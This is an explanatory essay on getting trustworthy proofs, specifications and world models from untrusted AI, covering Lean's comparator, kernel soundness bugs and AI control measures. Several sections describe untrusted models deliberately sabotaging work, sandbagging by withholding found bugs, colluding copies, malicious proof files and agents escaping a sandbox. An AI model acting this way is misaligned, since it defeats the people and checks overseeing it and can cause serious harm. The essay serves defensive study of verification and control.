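# Controlling untrusted AI that writes proofs, verifiers and world models

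## The pipeline and the ways to use an untrusted model in it

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which engineers equip an AI system with a mathematical guarantee about the effects of its actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined the family. Engineers build the guarantee from three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its environment. A specification is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. A verifier is a program that checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model.

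All three take a lot of skilled labour, and a frontier AI model is the obvious candidate to do it. Such a model may well be untrusted, meaning that it is capable and might deliberately produce flawed work. A model counts as untrusted if nobody can rule this out, even if nobody believes it is happening. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an overview of the field, lists among its aims a scalable process to get "not-fully-trusted AIs to produce highly trusted outputs". Whether that is possible depends on how much of the output somebody else can check.

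Dalrymple and colleagues set a condition for each part. The specification should encode how much risk a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must produce a quantitative result, such as a proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation grows. The world model must cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification, and where it cannot be exact, it should allow too many possibilities rather than too few. Without a world model, a verifier can relate a system's inputs only to its outputs, such as the command "open the valve", and not to the outcomes people mostly care about, such as a flooded basement.

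Testing alone is not enough, partly because testers miss things. Evaluators spent months on ChatGPT, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The more basic problem, Dalrymple and colleagues argue, is that every test assumes that the test inputs resemble the inputs in real use. That assumption fails if a system recognises tests and behaves well only during them. A proof does not depend on a sample of inputs, because it covers every situation that the world model allows.

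### A tank that must not overflow

The water tank is a standard example in this literature, and *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) already called it "classical". *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn, 2025) describes a tank with a steady inflow, an outlet that is open whenever the water is at or above an alarm level, and an overflow level that the water must never pass. In *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), the controller reads the water level only from time to time, as real hardware does, and no guarantee is possible unless the model limits the time between readings.

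Put the two together with some invented numbers. The tank overflows at 1,000 litres. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second, and the controller has no influence over that. The outlet, when open, drains 3 litres per second. The controller reads the level at least once every 10 seconds, opens the outlet if the reading is 970 litres or more, and otherwise shuts it. A safety guarantee for this tank needs five artefacts:

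- a model of inflow, which here is most of the world model: with the outlet shut the level rises by at most 2 litres per second, with the outlet open it does not rise, and at most 10 seconds pass between readings;
- a specification: if the level starts at or below 1,000 litres, it never goes above 1,000 litres;
- a controller, meaning the program that opens and shuts the outlet;
- a proof that the controller meets the specification in that model;
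- a checker, which is the part of the verifier that reads the proof and accepts or rejects it.

The proof is short. Take any reading at which the level is at most 1,000 litres. If it is 970 or more, the outlet opens, more water leaves than enters, and the level does not rise. If it is below 970, the outlet stays shut, and before the next reading the level can gain at most 2 × 10 = 20 litres, which leaves it under 990. Either way the next reading is again at most 1,000, and the same argument applies to the interval after it, and so on for as long as the tank runs. In symbols, with alarm level $a$, overflow level $m$, maximum inflow $q$, drain rate $d$ and longest gap $T$, the controller is safe if

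$$q \le d \quad\text{and}\quad a + qT \le m.$$

Mitsch and Platzer prove a closely related result, in which the controller sets the flow directly and may never choose more than $(m-x)/T$ when the level is $x$. They caution that the guarantee holds only if the real system fits the model. If the true inflow reached 4 litres per second, for example, the tank would flood even though the proof was still valid.

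The tank is an easy case for the framework, though. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for humans to read and check), and the tank's proof gets a 10. They grade specifications from 0 to 7, and the tank's gets only a 3, the level for hand-written statements of limited properties. A level 7 specification would encode everything that humans might want in all contexts. Their example of a hard case is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Formalising that requirement would mean defining harm and modelling the many facts about the world that determine whether a piece of advice is harmful.

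One objection to world models is that the world is too complicated for any of them to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, but an explicit assumption helps only if someone competent examines it, and examining it is much harder when an untrusted model wrote it and may have made it wrong on purpose.

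### What an accepted proof rests on

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that mechanically checks proofs. People or AI models write the definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. *Differential Hoare Logics and Refinement Calculi for Hybrid Systems with Isabelle/HOL* (2019) contains a water tank of this kind, in which a controller switches a pump on and off, and Isabelle checks the proof that the level stays between two bounds. The statement of a theorem is what the theorem asserts, including every definition it uses, but not its proof. For the tank, the statement includes "the level never exceeds 1,000 litres" and the definitions of "level" and "never".

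Inside the proof assistant sits a kernel, the small part that checks each step. The author of the tank proof can find it by insight, by brute force or by luck, and the kernel will still accept it only if each step, down to 970 + 20 ≤ 1,000, follows from the ones before. (Lean also has separate tools for rechecking a finished proof.)

A certificate is evidence, produced along with an answer, that a simple program can check. The tank's certificate could consist of five numbers and the two inequalities above, and checking it takes multiplication, addition and comparison. Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn express the tank's safety as a question for a solver: is there any starting level and any length of time that together lead to an overflow? If the solver answers "yes", it can give the level and the time, which anyone can check. But the tank's owner will rely on a "no", which solvers report as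 "unsatisfiable", and without a certificate that answer comes with nothing to check. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found defects in four solvers that made them wrongly report "unsatisfiable", including one in the widely used z3.

Certificates are also why people hope to use an untrusted model at all. Dalrymple and colleagues note that finding a proof can be enormously harder than checking it, and that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, so people need to understand that code but don't have to read the proof.

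The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted result to be true. It is usually larger than people expect. Philipp built a set of checkers around Isabelle's kernel. Besides the kernel, he lists as trusted the tools that turn verified definitions into running programs, the code that reads input files, the code that prints the verdict, and the human review of the specifications. In the tank example, the theorem depends on the kernel and its axioms. The claim that this particular tank will not flood also depends on the level sensor, the valve, the translation of the controller into machine code, and the figure of 2 litres per second.

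A checker's soundness matters more here than its completeness. Soundness means that a checker never accepts a false claim. An unsound checker might accept an alarm level of 990 litres, even though a reading of 989 can rise to 1,009 before the controller looks again. Completeness means that a checker accepts every valid proof it is meant to handle. An incomplete checker might reject a valid proof for 970 because its arithmetic is arranged in an unfamiliar way. Somebody then has to rewrite the proof, but the basement doesn't flood. Philipp deliberately gives up completeness, writing that a correct certificate his checkers reject "costs coverage, never soundness".

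### Why the author is an AI

Until recently, formal proof was limited to a few high-value systems because it required expensive human expertise. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* mentions cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, and says even experts find the work slow and error-prone. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C with a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) says experts worked on that specification for years before any proof was worth having.

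AI has reduced the work needed to produce proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company's model Claude, in a collaboration with the firm Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs rule out crashes at 239 specified entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a modelled processor and operating system. Those conditions are a world model and a specification, and the result is only as good as they are. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote all the theories, proofs and code. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no human read the rest.

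The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, which had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for this kind of work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it dropped the plan because general frontier models had improved so fast that Dalrymple, who then led the programme, expected many of the needed abilities to arrive anyway. The plan's £18 million went towards tools for those models to use, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026.

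Engineers can write the model of a water tank by hand, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could do the same for a system that deals with human users, an economy or an ecosystem. They suggest that language models write such world models as programs, in addition to writing proofs. They also propose that AI draft candidate specifications, criticise them, and produce cases in which two candidates disagree.

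A kernel can check the proof no matter who wrote it, but it cannot check whether the inflow figure is true or whether the specification is the one the owner wanted. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann writes, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so humans need to audit these carefully. Under the plan to let AI write all three parts, it would also write the parts where mechanical checking is weakest. Ammann assumes that AI can help a great deal "without needing to be blindly trusted", but also concedes that how much the models can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

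### Honest error and sabotage

An honest error is a flaw that its author did not intend, while sabotage is a deliberate flaw made to look like sound work. In the tank example, either can produce an alarm level of 990 where 970 belongs, and a reviewer cannot tell from the file which it was. The effect on that tank is the same either way, but the distinction matters a lot when deciding how far to rely on the author's other work.

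Suppose an AI writes controllers for 1,000 tanks, and a flawed controller lets its tank overflow. An overflow costs £100 at 999 of the tanks and £100 million at the last, which stands above a town. An honest AI that gets one controller in a thousand wrong at random causes an expected loss of about £100,000. A saboteur that spoils only the controller above the town is also 99.9% accurate, but causes a loss of £100 million. If $p_i$ is the chance of a flaw in controller $i$ and $h_i$ is the harm it would do, the expected loss is $\sum_i p_i h_i$. Average accuracy fixes only the mean of the $p_i$. Given the harms, that mean is enough to calculate the expected loss when errors are unrelated to harm, but not when a saboteur chooses where to put them.

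Sampling the author's past work does not fix this problem, because a sample is representative of the rest only if the author treats both alike. The problem can also arise when the author does not want a flood. Philipp requires his design to hold against an agent that behaves like an adversary rewarded for a passing verdict, though he does not assume that his agents are malicious in any targeted way.

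Soundness is attractive because a sound checker never accepts a false claim, whoever submits it, so the author's motives don't matter for the claims it covers. Dalrymple argued similarly in ARIA's interview that a trusted kernel is much harder for an AI to game than a set of tests, because the AI must prove its code correct in every case.

The untrusted model's motives still matter for everything the kernel does not check, including the inflow figure, the wording of the specification, and any bug search the model is asked to do. A model can sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability, for example by not reporting a bug it has found.

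AI control is research on getting useful work out of models that might be working against their users, and it offers several measures for this remainder. A trusted model, meaning a weaker AI that its users judge unlikely to sabotage their work, can review what the untrusted model wrote, or repair doubtful work before the users receive it. A second copy of the untrusted model can also act as reviewer. It is more capable than the trusted model, but using it requires precautions against collusion between the copies. In sabotage evaluations, testers have a model attempt sabotage to measure how much of it would get through. Software testers have long used a simpler method, the planted defect, which is a known flaw they insert to see whether the checks catch it. In the tank example, an alarm level of 990 could serve as the planted defect.

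## Deciding what a machine can check and what must be judged

Someone who receives work from an untrusted model should first list every artefact in it and, for each one, the claims that people will rely on. They should then sort the claims into those a program checks, those a reviewer judges, and those everyone assumes. They should sort claims rather than whole files because a single file usually contains more than one kind. In the tank proof, for example, a kernel checks the steps, a person judges whether the specification is what the owner wants, and most users assume that the kernel has no bugs.

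| Artefact | A program can check | A reviewer must judge | People usually assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps | Whether any extra axioms are acceptable | The kernel is sound and the axioms are consistent |
| Solver answer | For "satisfiable", that the example works; for "unsatisfiable" or "optimal", that the certificate is valid, if there is one | Whether the question put to the solver is the right one | The certificate checker reads the question correctly |
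| Checking program | The source code meets its specification, if a proof comes with it | Whether that specification demands enough | The compiler, the hardware and the code that prints the verdict all work |
| Statement | It is well formed and gives the expected results on known examples | Whether it means what the owner wants | The owner has thought of every requirement |
| World model | It runs and agrees with recorded data | Whether it allows everything the real system can do | Nothing outside the model matters |
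| Report of "no bug found" | The listed tests ran and passed | Whether the search was thorough and the report honest | Untried inputs behave like the tried ones |

The second column lists what a program could check, but a claim belongs there only if a program has checked it. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, an AI generated code from a formal specification. The study's proofs are about the specification. Nobody proved that the code implements it, so that was an assumption in this project, even though it is the kind of claim a machine can check.

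A solver can produce a valid certificate for the wrong problem. Philipp found that one solver, Sundance, ignored the commands that withdraw an assumption, so it solved a different problem from the one in the file and correctly proved that problem unsatisfiable. An answer of "optimal" warrants the same suspicion as "unsatisfiable" because both are claims about every alternative. Another solver in Philipp's tests reported a solution as optimal when a better one existed.

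Machine checks also differ a lot in strength. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote security software and proved properties of it. The prover established all 49,280 conditions it was given, but for most modules these only ruled out run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. No proof caught the error because nobody had specified the order of the fields. When the code connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the opening handshake succeeded but the first encrypted packet failed.

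Philipp therefore labels each property as proven, validated (a tool other than a prover checked it, for instance against published test values) or tested (the code worked with somebody else's implementation). These labels are worth copying into the table, because a proof covers all inputs and the other two cover only the inputs somebody tried. Some claims can also move into the second column with a little work. A proof of what code computes doesn't show whether its running time leaks a secret key, so Philipp turned two timing tools into a pass/fail test that the code had to pass. Whether the user interface looked good was still a matter of judgement.

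### Does checkable output make an untrusted AI easier to control?

Many people who work on formal verification think a proof is good whoever wrote it. In *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, and says that if an AI proves its code correct, people can use the code without even looking at it. De Moura (2026), the chief architect of Lean, considers deliberate sabotage in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* He argues that code review can't reliably detect flaws that somebody has made subtle on purpose, and that an adversary who knows the tests can evade them. A formal specification defines "correct" independently of the AI, and a proof leaves no untested inputs where a bug could be placed.

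For the 1,000 tanks, proofs could greatly reduce what people have to review. Without proofs, people have to review 1,000 controllers, and a saboteur needs only the one above the town to pass. With proofs, a kernel checks all the controllers, and people review only the one specification that the tanks share and 1,000 figures for maximum inflow. The saboteur can still understate the inflow above the town, but that is a single number that an engineer can measure, and it is the obvious one to check first.

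The case against is that most tasks are not like this. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach hasn't solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time asking directly what could go wrong. The talk's example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Nobody could write that world model today, since biologists don't know what much of our own genetic material does. (Hatfield-Dodds also objects that neural networks are far too large to verify. That is true, but it matters less here, because the plan is to verify the untrusted model's output and not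 the model.)

Andrew Dickson makes a similar case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove anything about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk. He expected AI to help with proofs, but saw much less evidence that it would soon help with modelling and specification, where he thinks many of the greatest difficulties lie. AI has since made rapid progress in writing proofs, as he expected, but that progress doesn't settle whether he was right about modelling and specification.

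A commenter under Dickson's post replies that he attacks a bigger claim than his opponents need, because proving that a synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body. This seems right, but it narrows the specification, so the guarantee doesn't cover harmful sequences that aren't on the list.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers both Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. The argument continued in the comments on that post, where one critic called it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. A sound over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. For a water tank, "inflow is at most 2 litres per second" is one, if it is true. If nobody is sure of the 2 and the modeller cautiously writes 50, the new bound is almost certainly true but useless, because the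 outlet drains only 3 litres per second and no alarm level can then be proved safe. The disagreement is about how often people can find bounds that are both true and tight enough to prove something. This is easy for a water tank, but nobody has shown that it can be done for an economy.

The same critic approves of monitoring a system while it runs, but says monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the tank's guarantee holds only if the inflow stays at or below 2 litres per second, and a flow meter with an alarm can check that condition.

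Dougherty takes a middle position in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*. A proof closes the gap between the specification and the code, but it does nothing about the gap between the world and the specification. Dougherty therefore treats formal verification as one of several layers of defence, and is most interested in hardening software infrastructure. By Dougherty's account, Omohundro would rather try to close the gap between the world and the specification as well.

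How much checkable output helps therefore depends on the size of the second gap. It helps a lot when the statement is short and the relevant part of the world is little more than a computer, but much less when the specification contains a word like "harm". The critics are right that the difficulty moves elsewhere, but moving it can still be very useful if the remaining problem is smaller, as it is with the tanks.

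### The verified compression library lean-zip

Compression software ought to be a favourable case. The requirement is clear, and no model of people or weather comes into it. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, of the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a very widely used C compression library, into Lean. De Moura describes the steps. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran it against zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The result is called lean-zip. Its main theorem covers every byte string $d$ and every compression level $\ell$:

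$$|d| < 2^{30} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d,\ell)) = d.$$

Claude proved that compressing and then decompressing less than a gigabyte of data returns the original. The size limit comes from the proof, not from compression itself. The proof needed a cap on the number of computation steps, and Claude picked one big enough to finish the proof. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

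The theorem is strong, but narrower than it sounds. In the slides for a March 2026 talk, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented the code as proved correct "For every possible input", without mentioning the gigabyte limit. A second restriction, which is easier to miss, is that the theorem covers only decompressing what lean-zip itself has compressed. It doesn't cover files from strangers, which people also decompress in practice. The theorem would hold even for two programs that copied their input unchanged, which is one reason it matters that lean-zip also passed zlib's tests.

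*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts how a blogger set Claude to look for bugs in lean-zip in April 2026. The main method was fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it misbehave. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up early on code it knew was verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the verified code but led to the discovery of two bugs elsewhere.

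The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. An archive contains a header that gives the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program. The ordinary unzip program checks the figure first. Nobody had stated a theorem about the archive reader, so the fault was a missing specification and not a failed theorem.

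The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for jobs such as reserving memory. To store an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24 + n$ bytes, and it did the addition in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps round to zero at $2^{64}$. For the largest possible request the sum is

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

So the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released by the time the blogger wrote, and a fix was pending. The runtime is part of the running program's trusted base, but it is not part of the kernel. It failed to match Lean's mathematical definition of an array, which has no 64-bit limit on this sum. The main theorem is about that definition, so it is still true.

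A similar archive could trigger either bug. If someone had specified that the declared size must never exceed the size of the file, and proved that lean-zip enforced this limit, lean-zip would not have passed the impossible request to the runtime. The runtime bug would have remained, and other programs could still have triggered it.

This is decent evidence for both sides of the dispute over checkable output. The proofs seem to have worked where people applied them. The blogger recalls a similar pattern in an earlier study of the CompCert compiler, where testers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes. But lean-zip was an easy target for verification, and the bugs were in places where someone reading the headline theorem would not have thought to look. A sorted list of claims would have shown that nothing about the archive reader had been checked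 and that the runtime was assumed to be correct. The list wouldn't have found either bug, but a tester could have used it to decide where to run fuzzers.

### What a safety proof leaves open

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain in terms of logic why testing and proof differ in this way, and what a proof still takes for granted. Let $\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$ mean that program $P$, run on input $x$, has broken its specification within $s$ steps. Anyone can settle a single case by running the program for that long. The two claims that people care about are

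$$\text{unsafe: } \exists x\,\exists s\;\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s) \qquad\qquad \text{safe: } \forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s).$$

Logicians call the claim that a program is unsafe a $\Sigma_1$ statement, because a single example can establish it. For lean-zip's archive reader, a 156-byte archive was enough. The claim that a program is safe is a $\Pi_1$ statement, which passing tests can't establish unless they cover every case.

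Kang and Kim show that even if the best AI bug-finder in the world finds no bugs in a program, that doesn't prove the program is safe. Their argument covers any search in which an AI proposes inputs, a program tries them, and the search reports "none found" when its budget runs out. Turing's work on the halting problem implies that, under mild conditions on the specification, no procedure can sort all programs correctly into safe and unsafe. If the search wrongly reported "none found" for only finitely many unsafe programs, somebody could put those programs in a table, check each new program against the table before searching, and so sort every program correctly. Since that is impossible, the search must be wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs.

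This result concerns all programs at once and does not establish how likely a good search is to miss a bug in a particular one. Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state, but this is impractical because even a controller with a single kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

The result also does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. The usual way is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, is preserved by every step, and rules out a violation. The tank's proof uses an invariant whose main part is "at most 1,000 litres at each reading".

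Even then, Kang and Kim point out, the proof shows that the deployed system is safe only if four further things are true:

- The verifier is sound. This can fail, and in 2026 Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs in its kernel that AI had helped to find.
- The axioms are consistent.
- The definitions capture what people mean by "safe".
- The model fits the deployed system, which can do nothing that the model rules out.

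The second condition holds if the axioms are consistent. Suppose the axioms prove $P$ safe when it isn't. Then some input $x_0$ breaks the specification after some number of steps $s_0$. Confirming this takes only a finite calculation, and the axioms are strong enough to prove the result of any such calculation. So they would prove both that $P$ is safe and that it isn't, which would make them inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this strength cannot prove their own consistency, so something must always be assumed. Consistency is a good assumption because every proof from the same axioms shares it and logicians have studied it for a century.

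The failures in the examples so far come under the last two conditions. The archive reader had no definition of safe behaviour, and the SSH code had none for the order of its key fields. The runtime bug was a failure of fit, because the real memory allocator could do something that Lean's mathematical arrays cannot. Kang and Kim's own example is a sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026. Its testers had relied on a model of one component that left out something the deployed component could do. A proof based on that model would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

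Kang and Kim set a stricter standard than most engineers would want. They count a claim as assured only if someone has a proof of it, with no degrees in between. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a bound on the probability of a violation. For the last two conditions, we have little choice but to accept degrees of confidence, because no proof can establish that a definition matches what somebody meant or that a model matches a physical tank.

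The four conditions also differ in how often someone has to check them. A thousand tanks can share one kernel, one set of axioms and one definition of overflowing, so one careful review of those covers all the tanks. But someone has to check at every site that the model fits the tank. Dickson raises the same difficulty when he asks how a buyer can know that the machine described in a proof is the machine on the bench. An engineer has to visit the tank above the town, measure the inflow, and confirm that the valve and sensor are the ones in the model.

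## Checking a proof from an untrusted author

One kernel can check the proofs for all 1,000 tanks, so a bug in that kernel could let through a false proof about any of them, including the tank above the town. How carefully to guard against this depends on who wrote the proofs. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes four checks of increasing strictness and distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. An honest attempt may contain mistakes, but its author wants a valid proof. A malicious one "goes out of its way to trick or mislead the user", or exploits bugs. As a precaution, Lean's developers count unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

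A sound kernel accepts only valid proofs, but an untrusted author can still cause problems before the kernel receives the proof. A Lean file can change notation so that a familiar-looking statement means something else. It can also contain metaprograms, programs that run on the user's computer while Lean processes the file. Lean can't simply ban metaprograms, because tactics, the commands that construct proof steps automatically, are metaprograms too.

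### Check marks, axioms and replay

In Lean's editor, two blue check marks appear beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted a proof of it. They rule out an unfinished proof of that theorem, and also a wrong proof from a buggy tactic, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produced. But the proof may use any theorem or axiom in the files it imports, so the user is still trusting the people who wrote those files. The check marks are enough for most everyday work. An engineer who wrote the tank proof by hand, using a well-known library, could rely on them without checking further.

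The marks appear even if the proof depends on an unfinished lemma in another file. Lean allows an author to write `sorry` where a proof is missing, and it records the gap as an axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. The axioms `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are standard and harmless, while `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is unfinished. Someone needs to review any other axiom. If the tank's list included an axiom that inflow never exceeds 2 litres per second, for example, the theorem would be only as reliable as that figure. Checking the list is enough when the user trusts the authors to be honest but not necessarily to have finished the proof.

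A case from September 2026 shows the value of printing the list of axioms a proof relies on. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, includes a screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 with blue check marks beside a very short, invalid proof of that theorem. (Anthropic's genuine formal proof runs to 13 million lines.) The proof used a shortcut called native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code for a long calculation instead of having the kernel work through it, and the kernel takes the answer as an axiom. The fault was in a text-handling function that gave different answers in compiled code and in Lean's logic, not in the kernel. The axiom list revealed the problem because it had a fourth entry with "native" in its name. Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory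 fault about three hours after the report and a fix for the remaining mismatch after five days.

It is sensible to refuse native evaluation altogether when the author is untrusted. The stricter checks can't verify such steps anyway, because they have no access to Lean's compiler. This rule excludes `bv_decide`, a tactic for arithmetic on fixed-width machine numbers, which Lean's developers consider generally trustworthy in honest use. A proof about a controller's machine code might well need that kind of arithmetic. Refusing native evaluation therefore reduces completeness without weakening soundness, and the author can often prove the same thing more slowly without it.

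The axiom list is only as reliable as Lean's record of what the kernel has accepted. A bug or a metaprogram can add a theorem to that record without the kernel checking it. To catch this, a tool called lean4checker reads the finished definitions and proofs from the files Lean saves when it builds a project, and has the kernel check them. Lean's developers recommend running it automatically on every change to a project, partly to catch bugs in Lean and partly to deter simple cheating. This suits a project with many contributors who mostly know one another.

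Lean4checker is not enough against a determined adversary. It assumes that the saved files are well formed, but producing those files requires building the project, which runs the author's metaprograms. The developers warn that if one of these metaprograms has compromised the computer, no later check on that computer can be trusted.

### How comparator works

Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking any proof that might be malicious, including proofs from unaligned AI. They first built it to support AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI, where the organisers needed to trust Lean proofs that language models wrote.

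The user begins by writing a challenge file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. For the tank, the file would define the water level, the inflow limit, the longest gap between readings and the controller, and then state that the level never exceeds 1,000 litres. The untrusted model submits a solution file that contains the same theorem with a proof. A short configuration file lists the theorems to compare and the axioms to allow. The developers set out what happens next in Lean's *Comparator*:

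1. Comparator builds the challenge file in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which programs can read files but can write only to a few places.
2. It exports the result, also in a sandbox, as a text file that lists every definition and proof.
3. It builds and exports the solution file in the same way. The untrusted model's metaprograms run during this build, inside the sandbox.
4. It compares the two exports and checks that the theorem has the same statement in both, including every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly.
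5. It checks that the solution's proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It replays the exported solution through Lean's kernel, and through any other kernels that the user has chosen.

The export is the main improvement on lean4checker. When a program loads one of Lean's saved build files, the contents go straight into its memory, so a malformed file can do damage before anyone has checked it. A checker reads the exported text only as data and never runs any of it.

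Comparing statements catches misleading notation, because comparator works on the statement's internal form rather than the text a person sees. If the solution file defined "level" as the average level over a day, its theorem would look identical to the one in the challenge file, but comparator would reject it.

Sometimes the untrusted model has to supply a definition as well as a proof. For the model to write the tank's controller, for example, the challenge file must leave the controller blank. Comparator can check that the model's controller has the right type and that the model has proved the safety theorem about it. But a controller that never shuts the outlet also satisfies that theorem, and it leaves the tank empty. The developers therefore insist that another reviewer, possibly a human, always check definitions supplied by the solution.

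### What comparator still assumes

A positive verdict from comparator depends on several assumptions, which its developers list openly:

- The challenge file, and everything it imports, means what the owner intends, which comparator can't judge.
- The user hasn't already built the solution, or any other suspect file, outside the sandbox. Doing so could have changed the challenge file.
- The sandbox holds. This depends on the operating system and the hardware, and the instructions for comparator include a guard against one known weakness in the sandboxing tool.
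- Comparator's own code is correct, and the user runs it from an ordinary account without administrator's privileges.
- Lean's logic is sound.
- For any false proof, at least one of the chosen kernels rejects it.

The user can weaken some of these assumptions. For example, someone who doubts the sandbox can have the solution built on a separate machine and bring over only the build files, since comparator doesn't rebuild what is already there. The list of assumptions is the same for a ten-line proof as for one of 13 million lines, which is a large advantage over having people read the proof.

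Most of the items can be done once for all 1,000 tanks. The last item, the soundness of the kernel, is different because users can't ensure it by being careful, and it failed in the summer of 2026.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, not only in Lean. The rate of discovery in 2026 was new. Between 22 July and 21 August, Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs, most of them in the kernel, and AI models helped find at least five.

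Patrick Hulin found one of these bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel skipped a check on one kind of definition that it ran on the others, and the fix added that check. The developers explain in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) that the bug mattered only if a malicious metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel, where it could have cheated in cruder ways anyway. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so its users were safe from this bug.

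On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the conjecture that a simple rule (halve an even number, triple an odd one and add 1) eventually takes every positive whole number to 1. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement from which anything follows, and reported it.

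De Moura traces the failure to two unrelated bugs (quoted in skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). The official kernel was missing a check in its handling of nested data types. Nanoda had that check but failed to verify a name in another part of the proof. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report and released it the same day. In the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), they confirm that the kernel bug could get a false proof past comparator, and promise to invest in more testing and more independent kernels. Nanoda already had a fix for its own bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported earlier in the month, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

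It isn't clear why one proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suspects that models had simply become strong enough to find this kind of bug. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs. That is fair, but one AI-assisted project found two. Users also need to update every kernel promptly, because anyone can learn the old version's weakness from a public fix.

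The developers then reviewed the kernel themselves. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (10 August 2026) lists five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Two of the five affected people who used comparator with only the official kernel. The release also added several checks that address no known bug but make the kernel less likely to accept an invalid proof.

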